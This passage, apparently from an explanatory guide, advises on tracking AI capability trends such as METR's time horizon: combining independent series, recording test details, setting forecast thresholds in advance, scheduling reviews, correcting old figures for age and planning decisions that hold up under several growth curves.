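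### Follow several series built in different ways

One series can be wrong, or can be right about only one kind of work. Someone who followed only WeirdML V2 would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI found in three other measures, and someone who followed only those three might have thought it was universal. A useful set of series has different weaknesses:

| Series | What it is based on | What it can miss |
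|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Tasks of known human length, with automatic marking | Work that needs judgment |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many benchmarks | Abilities that benchmarks don't cover |
| OpenAI's research data | Agents' estimated success on employees' tasks | Work outside one company |
| Randomised trials | People's working time with and without AI | The newest models |
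| A private test | Tasks from the user's own work that AI recently failed | Everything else |

Detail within a series also matters. OpenAI reports its agents' overall success rates and breaks them down by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A manager deciding which of these jobs to hand over would get little help from the average.

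The series also have to be independent. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. According to Naam, Todd calculated this from Anthropic's internal capability index, using the past relation between index scores and METR's horizons, so it does not independently confirm the report of a working week. If that relation has changed, the estimate will be wrong even if the index is good.

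Cotra suspects that the time horizon will stop being a meaningful measure once tasks take several weeks. Debugging one failing test is a single task, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can do. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others did the parts, and together they might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead. Anyone following METR's chart should start tracking a second measure before tasks get that long.

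### Record more than the score

Each entry should include the date, the exact model version, the test version, the harness and the uncertainty. Without these details, a change in the test can look like a change in AI. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals more than two and a half months of progress, even though the model was the same. METR notes that its new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, so a reader who had recorded those intervals would not have been very surprised.

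The record should include both the test date and the model's release date. A trend line uses the release date, but the test date shows which version of the method METR or another evaluator used.

It also helps to write down one's expectation before seeing a result, because a written estimate doesn't shift as new abilities become familiar. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier quickly become unremarkable, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of the pace.

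### Decide in advance what would change your mind

Almost any result can seem to fit a favourite curve in hindsight. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for more precise terms and for intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. Its author spelled out a definition and, using it, gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

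Suppose the best horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. Four curves then give these forecasts:

| Curve | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 72 hours | 131 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 113 hours | 320 hours |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 117 hours | about 420 hours |

Someone tracking AI could write down that, in November 2027, a result below 70 hours will favour the plateau, one between 70 and 200 hours will favour the seven-month doubling, and one above 200 hours will favour one of the two faster curves. Each boundary is roughly the geometric mean of the forecasts on either side. The note should also cover a result that is only a lower limit, such as "at least 100 hours", which would be evidence against a plateau but wouldn't distinguish between the other three curves.

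Measurement error limits how soon such a test can give a clear result. If each of two estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and their errors are independent, the ratio between them could be off by a factor of about 2.7. A trend that doubles every four months differs from a plateau by that much in less than six months, and one that doubles every seven months does so in about ten. The two trends take about 13 months to differ from each other by that much. Estimates that share the same tasks are easier to compare, and a line through several models is more precise than two points, so a careful tracker may get a clear result somewhat sooner. The last two rows of the table remain too close to distinguish for more than a year.

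### Review on a schedule

Quarterly reviews are frequent enough given these error margins. In three months, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 if it doubles every four months, or 1.35 if it doubles every seven. Both increases are smaller than the usual factor-of-two error in a single estimate.

Reviewing the forecast after every release produces more false alarms than reviewing it quarterly. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of looking like a change of pace by luck. After 12 releases, about six weeks' worth at the pace of autumn 2026, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. With the same error rate, four quarterly reviews have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. More frequent data may not improve people's intuition either. Wagenaar and Timmers reported in 1978 that people who saw more points of an exponential series didn't extrapolate it better.

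Some events should prompt a review before the next scheduled one. A school might reopen its exam policy when a model passes nine of its ten test papers, and a software company might do the same for code review when a model catches 95% of the mistakes its staff catch. The organisation should base each threshold on the decision it affects and set it before the model appears. A series also needs immediate attention when it saturates or its owner changes the method.

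### How out of date is an old figure?

If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a figure that is *m* months old understates the present by a factor of 2^(m/T).

| Age of the figure | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |

If the best horizon was 12 hours six months ago, the best now would be about 34 hours at the faster rate or 22 hours at the slower one. The correction applies to the best available model, since the old model hasn't improved. It assumes that growth has continued, so it can't be used as evidence of that.

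Delays add up. If researchers test a model three months after its release and publish six months later, a result read three months after publication is a year out of date, and the correction can be as much as eightfold. The correction for a one-month-old figure is at most 20%, which is too small to matter next to the measurement error.

### Planning a year ahead

In twelve months, the time horizon will be eight times as long if it doubles every four months, 3.3 times as long if it doubles every seven months, and unchanged if progress levels off. If a model can handle four-hour tasks today, its successor would handle 32-hour, 13-hour or four-hour tasks, respectively. Past data can't settle which of these will happen, so the safest plan is often one that works tolerably well in all three cases.

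Suppose a company has to modernise an old software system. It can pay people to do all the work now, wait a year in the hope that AI will do most of it, or pay people to do the urgent half now and postpone the rest. The invented costs below are in thousands of dollars and include losses from delay.

| Choice | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling | Plateau | Most it can lose compared with the best choice |
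|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Wait a year | 50 | 90 | 130 | 30 |
| Urgent half now | 65 | 85 | 105 | 15 |

Doing the urgent half now is the cheapest choice in only one case, but it never costs over $15,000 more than the cheapest choice. If the company considers a seven-month doubling and a plateau equally likely, waiting is cheaper on average only if the company gives the four-month doubling more than a 50% chance. A longer time horizon in tests may not bring equal savings at work.

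Splitting the job keeps options open, and so does signing a one-year contract with an AI supplier instead of a three-year one. A firm can also train staff to check AI's work, which is useful whether AI does a little of the work or most of it. Choices that are hard to undo, such as dismissing a team whose knowledge nobody has written down, need stronger evidence than a forecast that has moved by years within a few months.

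Thezvi applies the same test to much larger risks. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer.

### How institutions keep up

The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, began as an annual publication in January 2025. Later that year, its leaders decided that a yearly report was too slow and began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions, with the same standards of evidence and expert input.

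Bengio and colleagues give the figures behind that decision. In 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25%, and on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%. The 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August, so an official still using the January figure in August would have been wrong by a factor of three. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, they add, so a regulator who watched only the size of training runs would have missed them.

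The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. METR warns that its chart may lag behind model releases or omit some, so a government office that needs a regular figure can't wait for each update. Between updates, it can apply the correction for age and note that the result is an extrapolation.

Companies have begun to publish their own data over time. OpenAI released figures on its research agents in September and again in November, and argues that the law should require AI developers to track and report such indicators. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

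Outside checks on these figures are still rare. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment, and Mother Jones reports that the company is now giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This access depends on company policy, and legal requirements for independent audits are developing slowly. A public body that bases its tracking on one company's internal data could lose the series at any time if the company stops sharing it, so it needs at least one measure it can run itself on public models.
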